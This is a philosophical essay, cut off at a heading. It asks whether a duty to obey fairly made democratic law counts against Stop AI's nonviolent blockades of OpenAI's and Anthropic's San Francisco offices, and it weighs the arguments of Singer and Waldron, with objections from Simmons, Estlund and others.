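# The duty to obey democratic law as an objection to lawbreaking in AI protest

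## What laws have AI protesters broken, and what is the democratic objection?

Since 2024, activists in San Francisco who fear that advanced artificial intelligence will kill everyone have broken the law by blocking the doors of frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The democratic objection is that people who lose a political argument in a democracy must still obey the laws that a fair procedure has produced, and must keep arguing by lawful means. This is separate from the objections that the fear is exaggerated or that blocking doors does no good, and someone who makes it may agree with the activists about AI. The philosophers Peter Singer, Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano have each given a different reason for believing in such a duty to obey. Whether such a duty makes the blockades wrong depends partly on what the blockaders did.

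The best documented blockade took place on Saturday 22 February 2025 at the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The protesters belonged to Stop AI, a small group that wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the doors and invited anyone who agreed to join "this act of civil disobedience" (KQED, *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, 2025). Guido Reichstadter, another founder, locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door, and several members of the group sat down in front. OpenAI called 911. According to trial evidence summarized by the San Francisco District Attorney in *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business after Chaining Doors* (2026), the officers told the protesters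 that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

The most important fact that day for the democratic objection is that the protesters were offered the sidewalk. They could have legally given the same company the same message by moving a few feet. They could not have kept the door shut from there, but the office was closed for the weekend, so it is hard to say how much work the chain held up. The defendants did not emphasize this. They readily admitted to KQED that they had prevented business operations as charged, and said they were going to court to draw attention to their cause.

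This was not an isolated act. An organizer had announced in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that members would sit down at the gate of an OpenAI office on 21 October 2024 and, once released, would eventually return to block it again, until a court held them in custody. In December 2025 Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Defying such an order differs from trespass because the order names the person who must obey it.

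Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years, was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in the city. Prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanors over the February blockade: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot (the name of the offense, not an accurate description of the sit-in). Gazetteer SF reported in *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, and the San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026.

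Judge Michael Begert seems to have dismissed the charge behind one of Kaufmyn's four convictions, interference with a business. Her lawyer, Mishaan, said he did so "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and assembly. The dismissal rests on Mishaan's account, and Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026) still listed the charge among those behind the sentence while Kaufmyn was in jail. She had faced up to a year in jail, and the court gave her 14 days. It also imposed fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan expected her to serve seven days, because each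 day in jail earned two days of credit, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that a seven-day term began on 14 August. As far as reporters could tell, she was the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

Others have since taken similar risks. Some 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours on 10 August 2026, and the protest ended in arrests, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The next blockade to draw wide attention came on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public. More than 100 people rallied outside its San Francisco headquarters. Around noon, dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway, and private security could not persuade them to leave, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026).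 In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) describes seeing at least four people in handcuffs by 2:30 p.m. for blocking the lobby doors. Reichstadter was one of them. A police lieutenant told Pho that each would be ticketed, given a court date and released. The department had not confirmed any charges by the next day.

The demand at Anthropic was narrower than Stop AI's usual one. Protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Some addressed that demand to the labs, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), while others told Focal News that they wanted lawmakers to impose rules on the whole industry. This difference matters to the argument below because blocking a door to change a company's plans puts pressure on a private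 party, while blocking it to make legislators act is an attempt to reopen a political question.

The activists believe that the labs will soon have AI that can build better AI without human help, and that this process would end in systems that outdo people at everything, including keeping control. Stop AI argues in its published proposal that nobody should ever build such a system, because nobody can prove that it will never want something that leads to human extinction.

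### The terms of the argument

Kirchner's phrase on the bullhorn was apt. Civil disobedience is public, nonviolent, conscientious lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy. Neighbors who want a crosswalk practice it when they tell the newspaper their plans and then sit down in the road at rush hour. A driver who speeds because she is late does not, since she hopes nobody will notice and is not trying to change any law. Kaufmyn acted openly and told Gazetteer SF before her trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. The argument that follows concerns only blockades in which people physically obstruct the entrance to a lab's building without violence to anyone. It does not cover threats of violence, such as those that sent OpenAI's offices into lockdown in November 2025. The authorities believed those threats came from Kirchner, who has since separated from the group.

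The duty to obey is a moral duty to do what the law requires because it is the law. A driver who stops at a red light to avoid hitting a pedestrian has a good reason to stop, but she would have the same reason if there were no light. Whether she also has a duty to obey depends on whether she should still wait at the light at three in the morning, when the road is empty and she can see clearly in every direction.

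If there is such a duty, it is content-independent, which means that, within limits, it holds whatever the law says and does not depend on the law being a good one. Promises work in much the same way. If a man promises to spend Saturday helping a friend with any job she likes, he owes her the day even if she picks one he considers a waste of time, such as alphabetizing her records, but not if she picks a burglary. On most accounts, the duty is also pro tanto, which means that it has real weight but stronger reasons can outweigh it. If the man stops on his way over to drive an injured cyclist to a hospital, he does the right thing, but he still owes his friend an explanation for the lost morning. He would not owe her one if the promise had never counted for anything.

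Proceduralism is the view that a decision binds even people who think it mistaken, because of how people made it and not because it is correct. Suppose five friends vote on where to eat, and three choose a restaurant that the other two know is bad. If the two go along because everyone had an equal vote, their reason is proceduralist. If they go along because three people are more likely to be right than two, their reason is not proceduralist, because they are treating the vote as evidence about the food. An activist who has studied extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans, may have good grounds for thinking that she knows more about it than most voters do. That would weaken any duty to obey the law that rested on the majority's being likely to be right, but it would not weaken a proceduralist duty.

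### The objection in numbered form

With these terms in hand, the democratic objection comes to this:

1. A fair democratic procedure made the law.
2. Laws that come from such a procedure bind everyone who lives under them, including people who think them wrong.
3. A blockade of an AI lab breaks such a law.
4. Nothing in this case cancels the duty to obey or outweighs it.

Therefore the blockade is morally wrong.

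The conclusion follows from the four premises, so a defender of the blockades has to reject at least one of them. The conclusion is about morality, and the jury's finding that Kaufmyn broke the law doesn't settle whether she was wrong to break it. Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco District Attorney, made a different objection after the verdict, when she said that the jury had rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her objection applies only to blockades that endanger people, whereas the democratic objection would also apply to a safe sit-in at an empty building.

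Stop AI's writings contain a challenge to premise 1, the fairness of the procedure. The group cites 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63% said that regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligence. It infers that most of the public already wants AI development to stop. The figures don't establish this, since a person can want AI to slow down, or to halt short of superintelligence, without wanting to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, as Stop AI does. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, written by an organizer, accuses OpenAI and the US government of disregarding the will of the people, but concedes that answering a poll takes little commitment and that most Americans probably did not yet feel strongly. Still, if representatives kept refusing to act on what a settled majority wanted,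 that would be some reason to doubt that the procedure was working fairly. Elsewhere in the proposal, the group calls the government "tyrannical because they refuse to protect us against the harms of AI". This is a complaint about what the government has decided, and to answer a proceduralist the group would need to explain what was unfair about how the government decided it.

Singer, Waldron and Christiano defend premise 2, that fair laws bind people who think them wrong, but it is disputed even outside debates about AI. Some philosophers deny that anyone has a general duty to obey the law, even in a good democracy. They think people should refrain from theft and assault because these acts are wrong, and that a law against them adds no further moral reason to refrain. On this view, the driver on the empty road does nothing wrong by going through the red light if she has checked that the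 way is clear.

Premise 3, that the blockade breaks such a law, faces two difficulties, even though the defendants admitted what they did and a jury convicted one of them. First, if Mishaan's account is right, a judge found a constitutional obstacle to one of the four charges, so it is not entirely simple to say which valid laws a blockade breaks. Second, Stop AI is protesting against AI, not the law of trespass, and chaining the door defied a democratic decision about AI only if legislators have made one.

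Premise 4 claims both that the duty to obey is not cancelled and that it is not outweighed, and a defender of the blockades might dispute either claim. A duty is cancelled when it no longer applies, as when a friend releases someone from a promise. It is outweighed when it still applies but something else matters more, as with the injured cyclist. A defender might argue that no majority has the authority to gamble with everybody's life, so the duty never applied to this case, or might accept the duty and appeal to the stakes. Kaufmyn appealed to the stakes when she told KQED that she and her co-defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and asked what anyone else who believed this would do. A supporter of premise 4 can reply that the same people could have protested lawfully on the sidewalk a few feet away, so only the additional good done by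 chaining the door counts against the duty. Reichstadter thinks this additional good was considerable. By his account, the blockades won attention around the world and were the reason that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received a subpoena to testify about the danger. A court quashed the subpoena that December.

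## Why would losing a fair vote bind the loser? Peter Singer's argument

Someone who loses a political dispute has some reasons to accept the result whether they live in a dictatorship or a democracy, such as staying out of jail and sparing everyone a fight. In *Democracy and Disobedience*, Singer (1973) looked for reasons to obey that exist only in a democracy. He began with simple, small-scale societies, worked out what people would owe to an ideal democracy, and then asked how closely existing governments resemble it.

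A student common room can serve as a small-scale society. Thirty students share it, and their common fund pays for one newspaper. Ruth thinks the newspaper is racist, and she could take it away early each morning before anyone else reads it. The students might choose the newspaper in one of three ways. In the first, one student chooses it because he has always chosen everything and nobody has managed to stop him. In the second, the oldest member chooses it by custom. In the third, the students meet, argue and vote, and Ruth loses by 18 to 12.

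Ruth has some reasons to leave the newspaper alone no matter how the room chose it. Other people want to read it, and if she takes it, someone who hates the radio may take the radio. Any settled way of ending quarrels is also worth something. Singer says in his textbook *Practical Ethics* that this last reason holds in any society with an established and peaceful method of resolving disputes. If the students voted, Ruth has two further reasons. The vote was a fair compromise, and she took part in it.

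### Fair compromise

Without a decision procedure, each student who insists on her own choice of newspaper is in effect claiming to be dictator over something that thirty people share, and these claims can't all succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* presents Singer as arguing that democracy is a peaceful and fair compromise among such rival claims to rule. Each person gives up as much as the others do and gets an equal say in return.

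1. The members need a common decision and disagree about what it should be.
2. Each of them could try to force her own view on the rest, and none has a claim to rule that the rest accept.
3. Equal votes require the same concession from everyone, which is to give up the last word.
4. A member who overrides the result takes back her own concession while the others go on making theirs.

Therefore each member has a reason to accept the result that she would not have if a dictator had made the decision.

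The argument depends mostly on step 4. The 18 students who outvoted Ruth were willing to accept a different newspaper if they had lost. When she takes the paper, they have made that concession for nothing. If she takes it in the dictator's common room, she doesn't defeat any such concession, because the dictator never made one.

The argument does not assume that the 18 are probably right about the newspaper. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer notes that if 49 percent of a population can be wrong, so can 51 percent. He quotes the American writer Henry David Thoreau, who dismissed voting as "a sort of gaming", and partly agrees with him. Putting a moral question to a vote is a gamble that the right answer will attract more votes than the wrong one, and people often lose that gamble. But cowboys who agree to settle matters of honor at poker do better than those who settle them with guns, even though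 a good hand of cards has nothing to do with honor.

A fair compromise need not be perfectly fair. Suppose two sisters each sincerely believe that their mother promised the house to her. The mother left no will and there were no witnesses, so the sisters sell the house and split the money equally. If the mother did promise it to the elder sister, a perfectly fair outcome would have given that sister everything. The split was still a fair compromise, because neither sister could prove her claim and each gave up half of what she claimed.

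Singer needs only this weaker kind of fairness. If he had to show that equal votes were perfectly fair, anyone with a different theory of fairness could claim that the result didn't bind her. Ruth might say that the people whom the newspaper insults should count for more than the people who read it for the football. An AI activist might say that someone who has studied extinction risk for years should have more influence than someone who has never thought about it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill similarly suggested extra votes for the better educated. Singer asks in reply whether people could ever agree on who deserves the extra votes. On AI, both the activists and the engineers inside the labs would claim them. Singer adds that many people would accept a benevolent despot if they could choose the despot, but he thinks that without majority rule, whoever commands the greatest force would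 rule.

This defense applies only in societies where people think of themselves as equals. Singer concedes that in an ideal feudal society, where lord and vassal both regard their ranks as natural, nobody challenges the lord, so there is nothing to compromise about.

People can also disagree about the compromise itself. One student wants a simple majority, another wants two-thirds, and a third wants to draw lots. If they vote on which method to use, they first need a method for that vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an infinite regress. Singer gives a partial answer in *Practical Ethics*. He argues that when people have no agreed way of choosing another distribution of power, one vote each is "uniquely acceptable" because every alternative gives somebody less. A two-thirds rule, for instance, favors whoever likes the newspaper the room already has. Drawing lots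 is harder to dismiss, since a lottery also treats everyone equally. The philosopher David Estlund makes a similar point by asking why, if fairness were all that mattered, people shouldn't settle political questions by tossing a coin. This seems to refute the claim that one vote each is uniquely acceptable, but not the claim that a vote is a fair compromise. If the students had agreed to toss a coin, Ruth would have much the same reason to accept the result.

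A more serious worry is that a good reason for having democracy may not be a reason for obeying it. Someone can think voting is better than every alternative and still deny that a loser owes the winners anything. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives two examples that make this denial plausible, although he used them against other philosophers.

In one of Simmons's examples, some people in Montana set up an institute to help philosophers find jobs and circulate their papers. It distributes its benefits justly and pays for them out of members' dues. The institute then expands eastward, and a philosopher in the East gets a letter asking him to pay. Simmons thinks it obvious that he has no duty to do so, however just the institute is. In the other example, the water in a neighborhood is polluted, and a majority at a residents' meeting votes to dig a well and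 share the cost. Jones votes against it and says he wants nothing to do with the scheme. Simmons thinks Jones does come to owe his share, but only because he later goes to the well at night and takes the water, not because he lost the vote.

A defender of Singer can agree about both cases. The neighbors can dig their well without Jones, and the institute can help other philosophers without the one who threw away the letter. Neither man imposes his choice on anyone. The common room is different because whoever takes the newspaper away takes it from all thirty. Decisions about frontier AI resemble the newspaper more than the well. If a lab builds a system that kills everyone, it kills the people who voted against building it, and if a government bans such systems, people who wanted them go without.

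The defense does narrow what Singer has shown. Fair compromise gives Ruth a reason not to impose her own answer to a question that a fair vote has settled, but much less reason to obey laws she can break without imposing anything on anyone. An activist who crosses an empty street against the light on her way to a rally, for example, imposes no decision on others.

### Participation

Ruth also voted, and Singer thinks this gives her a separate reason to accept the result. He compares voting to drinking in rounds. Four acquaintances are at a bar. Three of them take turns buying drinks for everybody, and the fourth, Dan, accepts a glass each time. When his turn comes, he gets up to leave and points out that he never agreed to buy anything. That is true, but the others spent their money believing he would do the same. He could see that they believed it, and he could have corrected them at any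 point by offering to pay for his own. Dan owes them a round just as if he had promised one. Singer calls this quasi-consent.

Voting creates a similar expectation. People who watch Ruth argue her case, raise her hand and wait for the count will assume that she means to accept the result, as they would have accepted it if she had won. They rely on that assumption when they treat the matter as closed. It makes no difference if Ruth secretly intended to take the newspaper whatever the result, just as it would not excuse Dan if he had always planned to slip out before his round.

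An activist might vote for candidates who promise to restrict AI, write to her senator and testify for a bill to ban smarter-than-human systems, then chain the door of a lab a week after the bill fails. If the bill had passed by one vote, she would have expected OpenAI to obey it, however foolish its executives thought it was. They could reasonably expect her, in turn, to accept its defeat. Her testimony may do more than her vote to oblige her to accept the result, because ballots are secret and nobody relies on a particular stranger having voted. The protesters at Anthropic who wanted lawmakers to act were also appealing to a body whose decisions they would want others to accept.

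Another activist has never voted or lobbied, and tells anyone who asks that Congress has no business deciding whether humanity survives. She has given nobody reason to expect her to accept the result, so she has not quasi-consented. The fair compromise argument still applies to her, because she could have had an equal say, and if she forces the outcome she claims a final say that others have given up. If the argument exempted people who don't vote, anyone could avoid the duty to obey a law by staying home on election day. The argument is harder to apply to a Canadian engineer living in San Francisco on a work visa, or to a sixteen-year-old, because neither can vote for Congress and so neither has turned down an equal say.

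Simmons would deny that consent explains any of this. He separates acts by which people really consent from acts that only "imply consent", and one way of implying consent is to do something that binds a person as if she had consented. Someone who joins a game of baseball, for example, may have to accept the umpire's calls although she never agreed to. Simmons accepts that there may be such cases, but he thinks that something other than consent must then explain the duty, such as the benefits that the player takes from the game. Saying that Dan is bound "as if he had promised" describes how much he owes without explaining why he owes it.

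Simmons also doubts that voting is usually an act of consent. He thinks the average person registers and votes with little awareness of participating in anything and no intention of consenting. A vote often shows that the voter approves of a candidate, but a person can approve of something without agreeing to be bound by it. Simmons also doesn't think other people's expectations are enough to bind someone. People who go along with a scheme lead others to expect them to do things they haven't agreed to do. If a man's neighbors set their clocks by his daily walk, they expect him to pass at four, but he does them no wrong by staying in.

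The best reply is that Dan owes a round because he accepted the drinks, not because of anyone's expectations. Simmons could agree. He defends a principle of fair play under which people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme must do their part in it. He denies only that the principle covers most citizens, who he thinks receive benefits without accepting them. A drink at a bar is "readily available", because Dan could have refused it. The rule of law, the army and pollution control are "open" benefits, which people receive whether they want them or not and can avoid only by emigrating. To accept an open benefit, people must take it willingly, know that it comes from others' cooperation and think it worth what they must contribute. Willie, a tenant in Simmons's example, enjoys the tidy yards in his neighborhood but would rather live among untidy ones than give up his weekends to yard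 work, so he has not accepted the benefit and owes nothing for it.

Simmons thinks that most citizens are in a similar position, either because they think government demands too much of them or because they see its services as something they buy with their taxes. He concludes that fair play explains the political obligations of very few people in very few states, and more likely of no one.

The political theorist George Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-Acceptance of Benefits*, sets a harder test for people like Willie. Someone who rejects a benefit she can't avoid escapes the duty only if she can explain how she would manage without it. Willie can pass, since he would put up with the weeds, but few people could pass if the benefit were courts and police. Stop AI would find it especially difficult, because a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI needs a government whose orders companies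 follow even when they disagree. But Singer was looking for a reason to obey that only a democracy provides, and Klosko's test doesn't supply one, because dictatorships have courts and police too.

The vote itself is a more plausible example of a benefit that people accept. Unlike national defense, which everybody in the country receives, a vote is counted only if someone casts it, so voting is more like accepting a drink. A voter uses a chance to decide what others must do, and she has that chance only because they are willing to accept the result if she wins. Simmons notes that the philosopher John Rawls, who had once relied on fair play to explain political obligation, later gave up that explanation for citizens in general but kept it for those who take special advantage of government, for example by running for office. A campaigner who has spent months getting an AI bill before a committee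 is closer to someone running for office than to Simmons's half-attentive voter.

Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, argues against Simmons that in John Locke's theory, express consent comes mainly from seeking to vote, not from voting. Davis is interpreting Locke, but his point also gives Singer some further support. A person who registers to vote is asking to join the body that makes the rules, which looks more like a deliberate choice than ticking a box every few years.

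The choice between versions of the participation argument matters because activists sometimes give warning, as Stop AI's organizer did in October 2024. If a member of the group had voted that November, nobody who had read the announcement could have expected her to accept the result quietly. The warning would therefore free her from the obligation to accept it if the argument relies on expectations, but not if it relies on fair play. Simmons imagines Jones going to the well in broad daylight and shouting that he will never join the scheme. He thinks Jones still owes his share because he takes the water.

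But some people vote only in self-defense. Suppose hijackers let the passengers on a bus vote on which of two mountain roads to take. A passenger who votes for the safer road has not agreed to the hijacking and may still grab the wheel. She takes no unfair advantage of the hijackers, because they have given up nothing. An activist who believes that the government is tyrannical, as Stop AI says it is, may think of her vote in the same way. Whether she is right depends on whether the election was a fair compromise, because participation can strengthen a duty to accept the result only if the procedure was fair.

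### From a common room to a country

The students in the common room know each other, vote on the newspaper itself and can leave if they hate the result. Most citizens are born into their state, can leave it only by emigrating and hardly ever vote on a particular law. Simmons thinks these differences defeat any argument that treats a country as a large neighborhood scheme. He says a scheme is cooperative only if the people in it are aware of cooperating, and he suspects that most citizens obey the law out of habit, fear of punishment or a belief that some crimes are wrong in themselves.

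This damages the argument from participation more than the argument from fair compromise. Whether a procedure asks the same concession of everyone depends on how it shares out power, and it can do this well or badly without anyone's thinking about cooperation. Singer himself doubted that real governments do it well. The last part of his theory in *Democracy and Disobedience* concerns how far Western democracies fall short of the ideal, and in the 1993 edition of *Practical Ethics* he gives some of the reasons. A majority of representatives may disagree with a majority of their constituents on any given issue. Voters choose between package deals, so they often have to support policies they dislike to get the ones they want, and no major party may offer a policy that most of them favor. The most important American decision on abortion came from the Supreme Court, and a simple majority of voters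 could not reverse it. (The Court reversed it in 2022.)

The same complaint could easily be made about AI policy. Someone who votes for a member of Congress because of taxes or immigration gets that member's views on AI as well. But a voter who wants the labs to go faster has to choose from the same packages of positions as one who wants them closed, so a policy's unpopularity doesn't prove that the compromise was unfair. The complaint is stronger where some people have much more influence than others over what goes into the packages, as OpenAI may have through its lobbying office in Washington.

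Northern Ireland, the subject of the case study that closes the 1994 edition of *Democracy and Disobedience*, is an example of a worse failure. One party, supported mainly by Protestants, won every election to the region's parliament from 1921 until the British government suspended it in 1972. Most people had a vote, but Catholics who accepted the results gave up the last word election after election, while Protestants almost never had to. AI activists, by contrast, have lost on one issue for a few years. The polls that Stop AI often cites show considerable public sympathy, and people who disagree with the activists about AI may be their allies on another issue next year.

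If Singer is right, the duty to accept a vote has more weight the closer a government comes to a fair compromise. Despite his doubts, he still gives the duty some weight in practice. In *Practical Ethics* he says that disobedience is easier to justify in a dictatorship like Nazi Germany than in today's democracies in North America or Europe, and that people in a democracy should be reluctant to coerce the majority.

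### Singer's later views on disobedience

*Practical Ethics* tests these ideas on four cases. Oskar Schindler illegally saved Jews from the Nazis. The Animal Liberation Front took videotapes from a laboratory where Thomas Gennarelli was experimenting on animals. Members of Operation Rescue blocked the doors of abortion clinics. Bob Brown led a campaign against a dam on the Franklin River in Tasmania.

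Operation Rescue is the closest parallel to the AI blockades, because its members also blocked doorways in the belief that people inside were doing something lethal. Singer does not think such a belief is enough to justify breaking the law. He says protesters can claim to be using illegal means to overcome flaws in the democratic machinery if a majority agrees with them, but otherwise they seem to be trying to force the majority to do something. He doesn't consider the obligation to obey a genuine majority decision absolute, but he thinks people should break it only in extreme circumstances. In his view, they must judge for themselves how grave the wrong is, because the majority can't be the judge in its own case.

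By the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer had added a chapter on climate change and given the chapter on disobedience the title "Civil Disobedience, Violence and Terrorism". He brings the two subjects together in a piece of journalism, *Greta Thunberg's Moment* (Singer, 2019), which discusses Extinction Rebellion's plan for thousands of people to block roads in major cities, without violence, for long enough to impose real economic costs. He argues that governments that fail to cut emissions are doing something at least as wrong as what Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the opponents of the Vietnam War broke the law to resist, and that the harm will probably be greater. He concludes that civil disobedience over climate change would be right if it can persuade governments to do what is necessary. He does not explain how imposing economic costs on people until they give in differs from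 the coercion he warned against in *Practical Ethics*.

Singer returned to the democratic objection after climate activists attacked famous paintings in 2022. Two of them had glued their hands to the frame of John Constable's *The Hay Wain* in London, and the prosecutor at their trial said that they, unlike the suffragettes, had lawful ways to pursue their cause, because "We have an established democracy." Singer answered in a column for Project Syndicate that the young and the unborn will suffer most from climate change and have no voice in the political system. Conservatives once said that women didn't need to vote because husbands and fathers protected their interests, and he suspects that present-day democracies have equally serious flaws that most people don't notice. Even adults between 18 and 35 hold few seats in legislatures, and the US Constitution bars anyone under 35 from the presidency.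 He mentions remedies such as quotas for young legislators, a lower voting age and elected trustees for future generations. Without such measures, he thinks, the activists can properly claim that their disobedience is justified.

This is less of a change than it may seem, because Singer's 1973 argument always depended on a fair procedure, and in the column he says that the procedure leaves people out. The 2019 article departs further from the 1973 argument. There he judges disobedience by how grave the wrong is and whether protest would work, without asking whether the governments had decided fairly. He doesn't mention fair compromise in either piece.

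Stop AI could borrow the argument about the young and the unborn with little change, since human extinction would cut short the lives of children who can't vote and prevent any later generation from existing. But legislatures also make decisions about public debt, pensions and nuclear waste that will affect people who have no vote, and if this were enough to release citizens from accepting the result, few important laws would bind anyone. People who expect AI to cure diseases might also argue that a ban sacrifices the unborn, and use that to justify chaining the doors of the agency that enforces it.

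## Why respect a majority one believes is wrong? Jeremy Waldron's argument

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, begins with people who want to do what is right but can't agree on what it is, whereas Singer begins with people who each want the final say. Suppose that Anna, Ben, Carla, David and Emma farm the same dry valley, and a builder offers to dam the river. The dam would water four of the farms and flood Emma's orchard. Emma thinks it would be unjust to destroy one family's living for the sake of the rest, while Anna thinks it would be unjust to let four farms fail to save one orchard. David worries that the dam might burst and drown them all. They can't dam the river for some of them and leave it alone for the others.

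In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron calls this kind of situation the circumstances of politics. People feel a need for "a common framework or decision or course of action" but disagree about what it should be. In *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, Latham-Gambi (2020) compares these to the "circumstances of justice" that David Hume and John Rawls described. If everyone had unlimited resources, nobody would need rules about fair shares. Similarly, if the farmers agreed about the dam, or if each had a separate river, they would have nothing to settle.

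Many disagreements need no common decision. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, gives the meaning of *Hamlet* as an example. Two people can disagree all their lives about whether a chatbot understands what it writes, but the law either allows a company to build a smarter-than-human system or forbids it, and everyone has to live with that decision.

Waldron assumes that most people on each side disagree in good faith. He doesn't mean there is no right answer. Emma may be right about the orchard, but she can't prove it to Anna the way she could prove it was raining, by taking her outside.

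### Why "do what is right" settles nothing

The farmers might agree that the majority decides unless its decision is unjust. Emma would then say that flooding the orchard is unjust, Anna would disagree, and they would be back where they started. For this reason, Waldron rejects the rule that a legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights. He credits Thomas Hobbes with the point that a decision procedure must settle the controversy that made it necessary without reopening it.

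An activist who promises to obey every law except one that lets companies endanger humanity is proposing the same kind of rule. An executive at a frontier AI lab could adopt her rule and keep building AI, because he doesn't think the law lets him endanger humanity.

A less obvious version of the mistake is to choose whichever procedure will probably produce the right results. In "The Constitutional Conception of Democracy", a chapter of *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron imagines a libertarian and a social democrat designing a constitution together. The libertarian wants procedures that will protect free markets, and the social democrat wants ones that will produce more equality. They can't agree on which procedure has the best results until they agree on which results are good, and if they could agree on that, they would hardly need the procedure.

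Emma can accept all of this without changing her mind about the orchard. Waldron accepts that someone can think a policy wrong and also think the government ought to adopt it because the majority chose it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this a paradox of democracy. Waldron thinks the same tension arises for any theory that covers both what people should do and how they should decide when they disagree.

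### What majority decision offers the loser

Waldron makes two arguments for majority decision. The first is that it doesn't require anyone to pretend to agree. If the farmers had to reach a consensus, the others might press Emma to say she had changed her mind, or to keep quiet for the sake of harmony. If they vote, she can lose and keep telling everyone that they are wrong. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, reports that Waldron finds it "disturbing" when theorists treat a split vote as a sign that somebody voted selfishly. An activist can therefore accept the defeat of an AI bill and still call the result a catastrophe.

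The second claim is that majority decision gives each opinion the greatest weight compatible with giving equal weight to all. A dictator's opinion has more weight than any voter's, but everyone else's has none. In support, Waldron cites a theorem from the mathematician Kenneth May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952).

May considered a group choosing between two options. In the notation that Hansen (2009) uses in *Kenneth O. May*, a vote for the dam counts as +1, a vote against as −1 and an abstention as 0. A decision rule takes the five farmers' numbers and returns +1 if they should build, −1 if they should not, and 0 for a tie. May set four conditions:

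1. **Decisiveness:** the rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes. A tie counts as a result.
2. **Anonymity:** if two people swap votes, the result stays the same, so it matters how many people voted each way but not who they were.
3. **Neutrality:** if everyone's vote is reversed, the result is reversed, so neither option has a head start.
4. **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is winning or tied, and one person moves toward it while everyone else stays put, that option wins.

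The theorem says that simple majority decision meets all four conditions and that no other rule does.

The five farmers show why. Suppose Anna and Ben vote for the dam, David and Emma vote against it, and Carla abstains. If the first four all reversed their votes, neutrality would require the result to reverse. But there would still be two votes on each side and one abstention, so anonymity would require the result to stay the same. Only a tie meets both requirements. If Carla then votes for the dam, it wins 3 to 2 by positive responsiveness. If David also changed sides, making it 4 to 1, the dam would have to win again for the same reason. By neutrality, three votes against the dam would have defeated it.

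Other rules fail at least one condition. Requiring four votes to build the dam would break neutrality, because three people could block it but not approve it. Giving David two votes because he once studied engineering would break anonymity. Declaring a tie unless everybody agreed would break positive responsiveness, because a fourth vote for the dam would not change the result. A coin toss fails the first condition, because the same five votes could lead to either result.

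May's theorem covers only choices between two options, as Goodin and List (2004) note in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, and AI policy offers more than two. Suppose three equal groups of legislators are choosing among a ban on smarter-than-human AI, a licensing system and no new rules. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers licensing, then no new rules, then a ban. The third prefers no new rules, then a ban, then licensing, because it thinks licenses would protect the biggest companies. A majority then prefers a ban to licensing, licensing to no new rules, and no new rules to a ban. The winner depends on which pair is voted on first, so whoever sets the agenda has more power than May's conditions suggest.

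Even with two options, the theorem doesn't show that the majority is right, since the dam may burst after a 5 to 0 vote. Emma could also accept the theorem and still lock her gate against the builders, because it covers only how votes should produce a result, not whether she has to obey that result.

It doesn't even show that majority decision is the only fair procedure, because someone can reject one of the conditions. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Waldron, who suspects that only majority decision shows people equal respect but doubts that anyone can prove it. The obvious alternative is again a coin toss, but Waldron answers that a vote gives each person a better chance of determining the outcome.

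The arithmetic supports Waldron. Suppose each of the other four farmers is equally likely to vote either way. Emma's vote decides the matter if they split evenly, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations, or 37.5% of the time. Her chance of deciding it would be only 20% if the farmers instead drew one ballot from a hat and followed it, and zero if they tossed a coin.

Estlund replies that this doesn't make a vote fairer than a coin toss, and that Waldron hasn't explained why a greater chance of being decisive matters. If it did matter, smaller groups would be better, since with three voters the chance rises to 50%. Estlund seems right about fairness in the narrow sense. But Emma might reasonably mind if nobody's opinion made any difference, even though everyone would be treated equally. Waldron needs to claim that people are entitled to a share in the decision as well as to equal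 treatment, which is plausible even though May's theorem doesn't prove it.

### The citizen who asks why she should accept the result

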